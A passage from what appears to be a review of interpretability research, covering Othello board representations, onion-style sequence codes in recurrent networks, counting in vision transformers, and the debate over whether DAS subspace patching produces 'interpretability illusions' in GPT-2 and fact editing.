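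Nanda and colleagues got the same result by adding a single vector at each layer. Pushing a square's representation towards "mine" or "yours" lowered the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc by pushing its square towards "empty" lowered them from 2.73 to 0.02. The earlier study was therefore right that the network represents the board and that this representation affects its predictions, but it was wrong about the representation's form.

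These edits work only if they cover enough layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour, and the edit held only after they repeated it at later layers. Someone who edited only one layer might have concluded that the network does not use the board state.

The result doesn't apply to every network trained on Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even in a one-layer network, but that only deeper networks use the board for their predictions. The training games matter too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on a network trained on championship games. That network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced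 a small share of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that all of them learned the board's layout. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a much weaker representation of the board after "myopic" training, which does not optimize the computation at each position to help with later predictions. The myopic network also predicted moves less well, so the comparison does not isolate why the board representation forms.

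Even the original network may not always rely on the whole board. From about mid-game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes read every square correctly. They suggest that shortcuts may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the network's representation of the board still works at that stage, lowering errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may combine shortcuts with the board.

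### How the network builds the board

Researchers have established that deep networks trained on random legal Othello games represent the board and use that representation, but they only partly know the algorithm that builds it.

Researchers understand best how the network tells empty squares from occupied ones. A square stays occupied once someone has played there, so the network only has to collect the moves so far. Attention heads in the first layer do this. Nanda and colleagues calculated from the weights the vector these heads write for a move on a given square, and found that it points almost opposite to that square's "empty" direction (an average cosine of −0.86). A probe for empty versus occupied squares is 76.8% accurate before these heads and 98.9% accurate after them.

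Ownership is harder, because the discs that a move flips depend on all the earlier flips. This eight-layer network cannot update the board after every move, as an ordinary program would, because each update needs the result of the previous one and so has to happen in a later layer, and a game can have 60 moves. The network represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the direction that represents a flip, for a disc that was flipped, lowers the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, but nobody has shown how this representation fits into the rest of the computation.

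One proposal is that the network applies many local rules at once. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work, a neuron in the second layer. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is correct when the move traps the discs on B4 and C4, because the whole line then belongs to the next player's opponent. But the rule does not depend on who owned those discs. If A4 was legal because of another line, C4 may not have changed colour, and other parts of the network then have to outweigh the neuron.

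Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts its activity from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of the opponent's discs.

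They then switched off the neurons for one pattern and checked the probability of the move it makes legal. As a control, they used boards where the same move was legal because of a different pattern. On the 48 playable squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, these were the effects:

| Effect on the move's probability | Legal through the chosen pattern | Legal through a different pattern |
|---|---|---|
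| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

This is evidence about normal operation, because these neurons were responding to real positions, not edited ones. It is incomplete, because in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

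The trees take the true board state as input, so they cannot explain how the network computes the board. They mostly describe how it chooses moves after that. The evidence that the network computes the board with local rules consists mainly of examples like the A4 neuron. Singh and colleagues also mention "flip" circuits, described by Maar in 2025, which pass changes of ownership along the sequence and do not follow such rules. The network may therefore compute the board from local rules alone, or from a mixture of local rules and something more general.

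Successful edits do not settle the matter, because different descriptions of the board pass the same test. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, started from the 192 directions that linear probes find, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. They replaced these with one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_c$ for each state, and a matrix *B* computed linearly from the activations. The score for state *c* on square *s* is then

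$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c.$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. It also recovered some of the board's geometry, since about 60% of the squares whose vectors lay closest together were neighbours on the board. Edits based on this probe and edits based on the ordinary linear directions worked equally well, leaving almost no errors. Lee and colleagues say this confirms a causal role for the structure they found, but the equal results can't show that the network handles squares and states separately. The researchers don't claim that it does, and they leave the link to the network's mechanisms for future work.

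In November 2026, Cao and colleagues reported that linear probes can also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and can tell apart two kinds of illegal move, those onto an occupied square and those that trap no discs. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing the directions the probes found makes the network break the rules.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

In Othello, new labels were enough to make a linear probe work. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks in which linear methods failed even though the variables seemed to be the right ones. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single state vector. Each network had to read up to nine symbols,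 drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. While repeating them, it received each of its outputs as its next input.

The natural hypothesis is that the network stores each position in its own subspace. The smallest networks instead use the same directions for every position and mark the position by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues built a toy version to show how this works. Write $e_b$ for the vector that stands for the symbol *b*, and let each symbol have 0.4 times the magnitude of the one before it. The sequence *b, d, a* then becomes

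$$h = e_b + 0.4\,e_d + 0.16\,e_a.$$

The output layer picks the strongest symbol, *b*. When *b* comes back as the next input, the network subtracts $e_b$. The strongest remaining symbol is *d*, and subtracting $0.4\,e_d$ leaves only *a*. The factor has to be below one half so that the first symbol always outweighs everything after it. With 0.4, the later magnitudes add up to less than 0.4/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67, however long the sequence is. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reaches each symbol by peeling off the one before it.

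No linear swap can change one position of such a code and leave the others alone. Replacing *d* with *a* in the first position changes the state by $e_a - e_d$, and the same replacement in the second position changes it by $0.4(e_a - e_d)$, which points in the same direction. A projection that maps either change to zero must map both to zero, so there is no linear subspace for the second position alone.

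Csordás and colleagues tested this on trained networks with state vectors of different sizes. They first used a form of DAS that also learns which of the rotated dimensions belong to which position. Next they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally they designed an edit to match the onion code. To replace the symbol *x* at position *j* with *y*, it changes the state by

$$h \mapsto h + s_j \odot (E_y - E_x), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b,$$

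where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are learned vectors for the two symbols, the scale $s_j$ has its own learned parameters for each dimension of the state, and ⊙ multiplies dimension by dimension. An edit counted as a success only if the network then produced the whole intended sequence:

| Success rate by size of state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear swap, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
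| Linear swap, pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Extra flexibility does not explain the onion edit's success, since for a 64-dimensional state it has about 2,200 adjustable parameters and the single-symbol swap has about 2,700. With γ and β both fixed at 1, which removes the exponential decay, the onion edit reached only 21%. The experimenter does supply the onion edit with the symbol currently at the position, an advantage the swap lacks.

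A control experiment makes it unlikely that DAS just works badly on small networks. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, so the networks could not remove symbols one at a time. In those networks, with the same 64 dimensions, swapping pairs of symbols worked 95% of the time.

Allowing nonlinear probes would not have solved the problem either. On the 64-dimensional networks with an onion code, a linear probe that predicted the whole sequence at once was 1% accurate, and a probe with a hidden layer was 4% accurate. A probe that removed one symbol at a time reached 97%. The state contained all the information, but a generic decoder did not learn the steps needed to extract it.

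The table also shows that a successful edit does not establish which code the network uses. The onion edit succeeds 94% of the time in the largest networks, where edits based on separate linear subspaces work perfectly. Csordás and colleagues think the onion edit's adjustable scales can imitate what those networks do. An edit with a fully flexible nonlinear map would be even less informative, since it could fit many algorithms that the network does not use.

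The best evidence for the difference between small and large networks comes from their gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state. In the largest networks, the gates for different dimensions close abruptly at different positions, so each position ends up with its own dimensions. In the 64-dimensional networks, all the gates close gradually and together, which produces the shrinking magnitudes. Csordás and colleagues arrived at the onion hypothesis by looking at the gates, which show how the networks encode the sequence during normal operation.

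A small network has limited room for separate directions. Giving each of 30 symbols its own direction in each of up to nine positions would take about 270 directions, while an onion code needs only 30. Large language models also have to fit many features into a limited residual stream, but researchers have not shown that these models use onion codes. An onion code suits sequences that a network reads back in a fixed order, but it would not let the network look up an arbitrary position directly.

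### Counting objects in images

Linear probes can also do poorly at a point in a network where swapping activations changes the answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on an empty background, which it did without errors. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and gives each patch its own token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network bases its answer on that token.

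Their main test used pairs of images. One image contained two objects, A and B, and the other contained only A. They copied activations from one image's run into the other's, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model's answer moved between "1" and "2". They also fitted linear probes to read the total count from a single token:

| Activations copied | Where copying changed the answer | Accuracy of the count probe there |
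|---|---|---|
| B's patches, or the empty patches in their place | Early layers | Low |
| A's patches | Middle layers | Rising, but still weak |
| CLS token | Final layers | Above 90% |

Surprisingly, copying A's token in the middle layers changed the model's count, even though A is in both images. Copying it from the two-object image made the model answer "2" for an image with one object, and copying it the other way made the model answer "1" for an image with two. This suggests that the token doesn't only describe A. By the final layers, probes could read the total from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer had any effect. Probes could also read the total from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, well before copying that token changed the answer.

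The network's design explains part of this mismatch. Object tokens can affect the answer only if the CLS token attends to them in a later layer. After the last attention step, they cannot affect it, even if they encode the count accurately.

The middle-layer CLS result is harder to interpret. When Huang and Chang replaced the CLS token there, the object tokens still came from the original image, and later attention could have overwritten the copied count. They suggest this explanation themselves but call it preliminary, and they did not trace the attention heads. One could test it by copying the CLS token and blocking it from attending to the object tokens. If the answer followed the copied count, that would show the network can use the count that the CLS token already holds in the middle layers.

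The probes on middle-layer object tokens may have done poorly partly because their test was harder. They had to choose among ten possible counts, while the copying experiment needed only a difference between one object and two. A token could separate those two cases and still poorly distinguish seven objects from eight. Lack of training data could also have hurt the probes, since they had only 750 training images for 768-dimensional tokens. However, the CLS probes did well in the same layers with the same number of images.

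The object tokens may also hold something other than the total. In one test with more objects, Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image that contained only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3, and it again rose only to 2 when the source image had four objects. One possible explanation is that each token carries partial evidence about the other objects, which later layers combine into a total. A probe for the total would then be fitted to the wrong variable, as the colour probe was in Othello. Researchers could check this by fitting probes for other quantities, such as the number of objects nearby or whether any other object is present, and then testing whether copying a token changes the answer as those quantities predict.

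## Name positions in a sentence: changing the answer through an inactive pathway

In the sequence-copying networks, linear swaps failed on information that the networks use. A swap can also succeed in a part of a network that normally contributes nothing to the answer. In 2023, researchers described such a case in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on a task whose mechanism others had already traced. They called the result an illusion, but the inventors of DAS and their colleagues replied that it was not one.

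### The task and its circuit

In the indirect object identification task, a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John handed some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed GPT-2's ability to do this to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and concluded that the results supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps.

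Four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. At the last token, they write a signal that steers attention away from the name in that position. When John is the repeated name, that is the second position in "When Mary and John" and the first in "When John and Mary". Name Mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

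Reversing the first two names changes the signal but not the right answer. If an experimenter patches only the signal from the reversed sentence into the original one, the Name Movers should avoid "Mary" and the model should answer "John". The signal has two values, so a single direction might carry it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to look for such a direction in two places at the last token. One was the residual stream after layer 8, which lies between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. The other was the hidden units of layer 8's feed-forward layer, where the earlier circuit study had found no significant contribution to the task.

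### How two ineffective directions make an effective one

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation. Patching along a unit vector *v* adds $(v^\top\Delta)\,v$ to the base activation. If the output depends linearly on the activation, with weights *w*, it changes by

$$(v^\top\Delta)(w^\top v).$$

The patch therefore works only if the two inputs differ along *v* and the output responds to changes along *v*. Makelov and colleagues point out that *v* can get these two properties from different places. Let *d* be a unit vector along which the inputs differ but to which the output does not respond. They call such a direction causally disconnected. Let *e* be a perpendicular unit vector to which the output would respond, but along which the inputs do not differ. They call this direction dormant. Patching along *d* alone or *e* alone has no effect, but patching along $v = (d+e)/\sqrt2$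 changes the output by

$$\tfrac12\,(d^\top\Delta)(w^\top e).$$

The difference along *d* determines how far the patch moves the activation, and half of that movement goes along *e*. An unequal mixture of the two directions has a weaker effect.

Their toy network takes a number *x*, computes the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), and applies the output weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is *x*. Only the third hidden unit contributes to the output, because the first has an output weight of 0 and the second, despite its output weight of 2, is always 0.

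The hidden states for *x'* = 5 and *x* = 1 are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by 4 in the first unit. Patching from *x'* into *x* along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ adds half of that difference to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when the input is 5. The third unit still holds its old value of 1, so the change in output comes through the second unit, which is inactive on every real input. Patching the whole two-dimensional subspace of the first two units instead gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so a patch can lose its effect when it covers more of the activation.

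### The feed-forward layer in GPT-2

A feed-forward layer can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an output matrix maps the layer's 3,072 hidden units to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so the matrix's null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Any direction *v* in the hidden layer is the sum of a part in the null space and a perpendicular part in the row space. Only the row-space part affects the matrix's output. If *v* works by activating a dormant direction, patching along its row-space part alone should have little effect.

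Makelov and colleagues measured how much each patch reduced the score gap between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 0% means no change, and one above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average. They also counted how often a patch changed the model's answer to the wrong name. The test sentences used names, places, objects and a template that did not appear in training.

| Location | What they patched | Reduction in the score gap | Answer became the wrong name |
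|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer 8 | Whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| | DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| | Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | Whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| | DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| | Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the DAS direction in the feed-forward layer removed almost half of the score gap, but patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly widened it. The direction lost most of its effect without its null-space part, even though that part has no effect on its own. Patching the direction made the layer's output along the direction that the Name Movers read depend strongly on the order of the names, which it had hardly done before.

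A larger subspace did not solve the problem. A 100-dimensional DAS subspace in the same layer reduced the gap by 62%. When Makelov and colleagues split each of its basis vectors into null-space and row-space parts and patched all the parts at once, the reduction fell to 17%. The split stops differences in the null space from causing changes in the row space.

They also tested whether the effect depends on what the layer has learned. They ran DAS on a feed-forward layer with random weights and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. This produced an even stronger effect than the direction in the trained layer, so a layer's position in the network may be enough to produce the effect. Any feed-forward layer between the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it receives the signal in its input, and usually keeps it readable in its hidden units. The output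 matrix has full rank, so some hidden direction can write the signal back to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most such layers to contain a direction that appears to carry the signal, whether or not the layer takes part in the task.

### A direction with known writers and readers

The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. The stream has no single output matrix, so Makelov and colleagues used the query matrices of three Name Mover heads to define the null space and row space. The row space has 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so a random vector's projection onto it would have about half the vector's length. The DAS direction's projection had 91% of its length. Removing the direction's null-space component barely weakened the patch.

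To check what the direction does, they calculated the gradient, which is the change to the stream that would most strongly shift the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. The DAS direction had a cosine of 0.78 with this gradient, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They then measured what every head and feed-forward layer writes along the DAS direction. Only the S-Inhibition heads' contributions depended on the order of the names. Unlike a successful patch alone, this evidence identifies which components write the signal on ordinary inputs and which ones respond to it.

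Another reason to trust the direction is that everything earlier layers write at the last token passes through the residual stream. No signal at that position can bypass the patch, whereas signals do bypass the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues give this reason and recommend running DAS at such bottlenecks. But the hidden layer of their toy network is also a bottleneck, and patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ works there. A bottleneck ensures that the patched activation contains the signal, but not that a trained direction tracks it. The evidence for the residual-stream direction comes from the heads that write and read it.

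### Editing a fact where the model may not store it

The same algebra may explain why editing a fact can work even in layers that don't seem to store it. A rank-one edit changes a feed-forward layer's output matrix from *W* to $W + ab^\top$, where *a* and *b* are vectors. ROME, a method from 2022, uses such edits to make a model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Its developers chose where to edit by looking for layers that seem to store facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that these edits also work in layers where the same kind of search finds no sign of the fact.

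Makelov and colleagues searched for one-dimensional patches with the same effect in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 40 pairs of facts that the model could complete correctly, they trained a separate DAS direction and patched along it from the last token of one subject, such as "Colosseum", to the last token of the other. The patches often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space part of the direction or patched the whole hidden layer.

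Each of these patches has an equivalent edit. Let $u_A$ be the hidden activation for the Eiffel Tower and $u_B$ the one for the Colosseum. Patching along *v* changes the layer's output by

$$a = \big(v^\top(u_B-u_A)\big)\,Wv.$$

For any *b* with $b^\top u_A = 1$, we have $(W + ab^\top)u_A = Wu_A + a$, so the edited layer gives the same output at that token as the patched one. The edit also affects every other token, but in their tests this barely changed the model's answers.

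Conversely, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits by interventions on a single direction. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space part of these directions, the interventions achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore work by giving the layer a new route from subject to answer, even if the layer did not store the old fact. This is not a defect, since edits are supposed to change the model, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

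### The Stanford reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (January 2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to the definition, the evidence and the word "illusion". They argue that overlap with a null space is normal, because real inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and the directions along which these vary need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix. A direction that faithfully describes the network can therefore have a large component in that null space.

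They show this with the third unit of the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true path. Its null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Between inputs 1 and 5, the hidden state changes by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with the row-space part is 0.8. Patching with that part therefore adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the hidden state, which raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the supposedly sound direction is an illusion. It also does worse than the suspect direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, for which the same calculation raises the output to 2.6.

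However, this result depends on using the row-space part at its original length of about 0.45. Patching the subspace it spans requires a vector of length 1, and according to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescales it. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, although they say it makes the discrepancy larger. The hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. The rescaled test also gives 5 for $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because the toy network's row space has only one dimension and patching it transfers everything the output depends on. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

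It can be informative in GPT-2, where the row space has 768 dimensions. Suppose that two activations differ only along *v*, so that Δ = *sv* for some number *s*, and let $v_r$ be the row-space part of *v*. The rescaled patch then adds

$$\frac{v_r^\top\Delta}{\lVert v_r\rVert^2}\,v_r = s\,v_r,$$

which the output matrix treats exactly like *sv*. A direction that carries the whole difference between two inputs therefore passes, however much of it lies in the null space. A direction that carries only part of the difference has no such guarantee, so a failure is a reason for suspicion but not proof of an illusion.

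Wu and colleagues also deny that the toy network has one true path. Between inputs 1 and 5, patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ adds 4 to the output, along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ subtracts 4, and patching the third unit adds 4. One can equally describe the network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, with two copies of the input, one of which is normally cancelled. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their example. They show that in rotated coordinates, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ carries the signal, one of the other two directions is disconnected, and the other is dormant.

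They accept that GPT-2's feed-forward layer could also contain two real signals that cancel, but consider this unlikely. Such a pair would have to exist in nearly every feed-forward layer between the heads that write a signal and those that read it, and the effect appears even with random weights. Their argument assumes that attention heads and feed-forward layers are separate units with different jobs. If one could freely mix activations from different components, it would be much harder to call the direction illusory.

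### How much a change in the score gap shows

The reply's most direct objection to the GPT-2 evidence is that the effect is small. In the feed-forward layer, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was between 0% and 4.2%, while the model answers about 91% of the sentences correctly. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own experiments, DAS reached 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward layer, so anyone who judged the directions by IIA would have rejected the feed-forward direction.

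They also object to measuring the reduction in the score gap. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the gap falls by about half without changing the model's behaviour. This shows how the measure can mislead, but GPT-2's gap is much larger. It averages about 3.3 on the test sentences, which makes the right name about 27 times as probable as the wrong one. Reducing that gap by 46.7% leaves the right name about six times as probable, which is a substantial change, although it rarely changes the answer.

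A low IIA also doesn't rule out that a component contributes to the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, so changing one of them may not change the answer. Wu and colleagues' results support this. When they ran DAS on the layer 8 attention heads one at a time, every head had an IIA of about 0%, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%, but the whole attention layer reached about 48%. Patching the whole feed-forward layer, or just its output, does not move the answer towards the wrong name, which is stronger evidence that this layer does not normally help.

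The feed-forward activations contain information about the order of the names, but the output matrix discards it. Sentences with different name orders separate clearly along the null-space part of the DAS direction, so the order can be read from it. The low IIA therefore does not support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the activations contain hardly any such information.

The reply is stronger against the fact experiments. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, which many directions could do without representing anything about landmarks or cities. DAS should learn a direction from many examples, and that direction should then work on new ones. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about DAS when researchers use it properly. The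 objection weakens the explanation of ROME less, because a ROME edit also has to produce one chosen answer for one subject.

### Comparing a part with the whole

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proposed using the effect of patching the entire activation at the same place as a reference point for the dispute. This involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself has computed there. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the opposite way.

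Makelov and colleagues describe the case where the output's gradient is perpendicular to the difference between the inputs. Patching the whole activation then has no effect, but patching along a direction halfway between the gradient and the difference does. When the angle between the gradient and the difference is smaller, patching along some direction still has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. The angle in the toy network is about 72 degrees, and patching along the best direction for increasing its output would raise it from 1 to about 9.3 when the source input is only 5.

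A search that rewards larger effects will favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS in this way at 18,221 places in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

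Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation shows how much of the effect the network produces at that place. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call the rest an illusion or evidence of hidden causal structure. The comparison does not establish whether the direction is right. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%), despite the evidence that the circuit writes and reads it. In the toy network, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden state, even though it is the wrong direction.

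### What survives of the two positions

Makelov and colleagues' central claim is that changing a direction can move the output as expected even where the network does not normally pass on the information in that direction. This claim still holds whether or not the effect is called an "illusion". Wu and colleagues are right that the null-space test does not settle which directions are faithful, and that the feed-forward direction was a poor match for the hypothesised variable by the usual standard. They would regard a well-supported case of this kind as interesting evidence about the network's latent causal structure. Such a case would show what the network can do after an intervention, but not what it does on ordinary inputs.

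The disagreement narrowed somewhat when Atticus Geiger, who had developed DAS and co-written the reply, became a co-author of the conference version of the original study. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) keep the GPT-2 measurements and the term "illusion", but they attribute the problem to naive uses of subspace patching and suggest that it is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

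*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* takes a middle position. It treats a patched state that no real input produces as harmless if the difference does not affect later computation, and as pernicious if the state activates hidden pathways or dormant behaviour. These criteria can conflict. In the toy network, the patched state (3, 2, 1) differs from the real state (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4). The output weights map this difference to zero, which meets the criterion for harmless, but the patch works through a normally silent unit, which meets the criterion for pernicious.

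A high IIA does not exclude dormant pathways either. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in language models and measured what share of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. On subject–verb agreement, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS used the planted pathways when they were easier to exploit than the natural mechanism. Because the pathways were planted, these results show that DAS can rely on them, but not how common they are in ordinary models. DAS can also mislead without a dormant pathway, for instance by using a spurious feature that is active on ordinary inputs.

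## Agreement, carrying and random networks: subspaces trained to fit a chosen algorithm

The more kinds of alignment map DAS can try, the more likely it is to find one that matches a chosen algorithm's outputs, even if the network does not use that algorithm. How much a high IIA proves therefore depends on which maps the researcher allowed. Ordinary DAS allows only rotations. Researchers using slightly more flexible maps have matched a network to algorithms it does not use. Unrestricted maps have even let them match algorithms to networks that have learned nothing.

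### Making gender control the number of a verb

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The model is then given an extra neuron, whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. But a swap along a direction between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number can make the model write "are" after "The man next to the counter" when the source sentence is about a woman.

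Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The alignment map joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two classes, to a steering direction, which changes the output, although the network does not connect them. The inactive pathway in GPT-2's feed-forward layer worked much the same way, but its steering direction was inactive on ordinary inputs. Here the model regularly uses the steering direction for the subject's grammatical number.

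A two-dimensional example shows what a more flexible map adds. Let the first coordinate be −1 for singular and +1 for plural, let the second be the gender neuron, and suppose that the model writes a plural verb when the first coordinate is positive. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (−1, 1). For any invertible linear map, swapping the map's first coordinate changes the base activation to

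$$h^{*} = h_b + \big(r^\top (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r^\top w = 1.$$

Here *r* is the first row of the map's matrix, which reads the difference between source and base, and *w* is the first column of the inverse matrix, which sets the direction in which the swap adds that difference. In a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same vector. With $r = w = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, swapping from "the woman" into "the man" adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural. A general linear map can have *r* = (0, 1) and *w* = (3, 1). The same swap then adds 2 × (3, 1) and gives (5, 1), which is clearly plural, while a swap between two men adds nothing.

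The rotation would also succeed if the gender neuron had larger values, such as −3 and +3. The swap would then add (3, 3) and give (2, 0), which is again plural.

### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature under three conditions. The first is that there is a steering direction along which moving the activation beyond a threshold *S* always produces one output and moving it beyond −*S* produces the other. The second is that there is a discriminative direction along which the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than *D* away from it.

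The third condition requires the classes to be far enough apart compared with the variation inside them. Suppose that the map multiplies differences along the discriminative direction by *a* when it transfers them to the steering direction. Inputs from different classes differ by more than 2*D*. A swap between them has to carry even the most distant activation across the threshold, which can mean moving it by *M + S*, where *M* is the furthest that any ordinary activation lies from zero along the steering direction. Inputs from the same class differ by at most *W*, and a swap between them must not cross a threshold, the nearest of which may be only *G* away. A suitable *a* exists if

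$$\frac{M+S}{2D} < \frac{G}{W},$$

because *a* can then be any number between the two sides.

None of these conditions requires the network to use the input's class to choose the output. The two directions can be perpendicular, or concern unrelated properties. Sutter and colleagues expect the conditions to hold often, since activations tend to cluster by features of the input. They also prove a version for rotations, which cannot amplify the difference, so the classes have to be further apart (*D* has to exceed *M + S*) and the limit on variation within each class is stricter.

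The proof also depends on the network giving the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs. It shows that swaps within a class leave the output unchanged, so the output after a swap matches the algorithm only if it matched before. The gender algorithm doesn't meet this condition, because it requires "are" after "the woman" and the model writes "is". Running the model without a swap is enough to reject it. The theorem is a greater concern for algorithms that match the model's ordinary outputs, since those outputs cannot rule them out.

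### Agreement in Pythia and carrying in Llama

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues applied a rotation, then a linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped one of the resulting two. The linear map stretches the plane along two perpendicular axes, which adds only three adjustable numbers to the rotation.

The first task tested the nonsensical agreement rule in Pythia-1B. The rule called for a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, although all the subjects were singular. The researchers trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. When both subjects had the same gender, they trained the map to produce no change. The map shifted the odds towards the chosen verb in many layers, most strongly in layer 4, and did so more consistently than a rotation alone.

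They repeated the task in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the chosen verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for the plain rotation used in ordinary DAS. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. We cannot tell from these figures how often the chosen verb became the more likely one, because that also depends on how strongly the model initially preferred the other verb.

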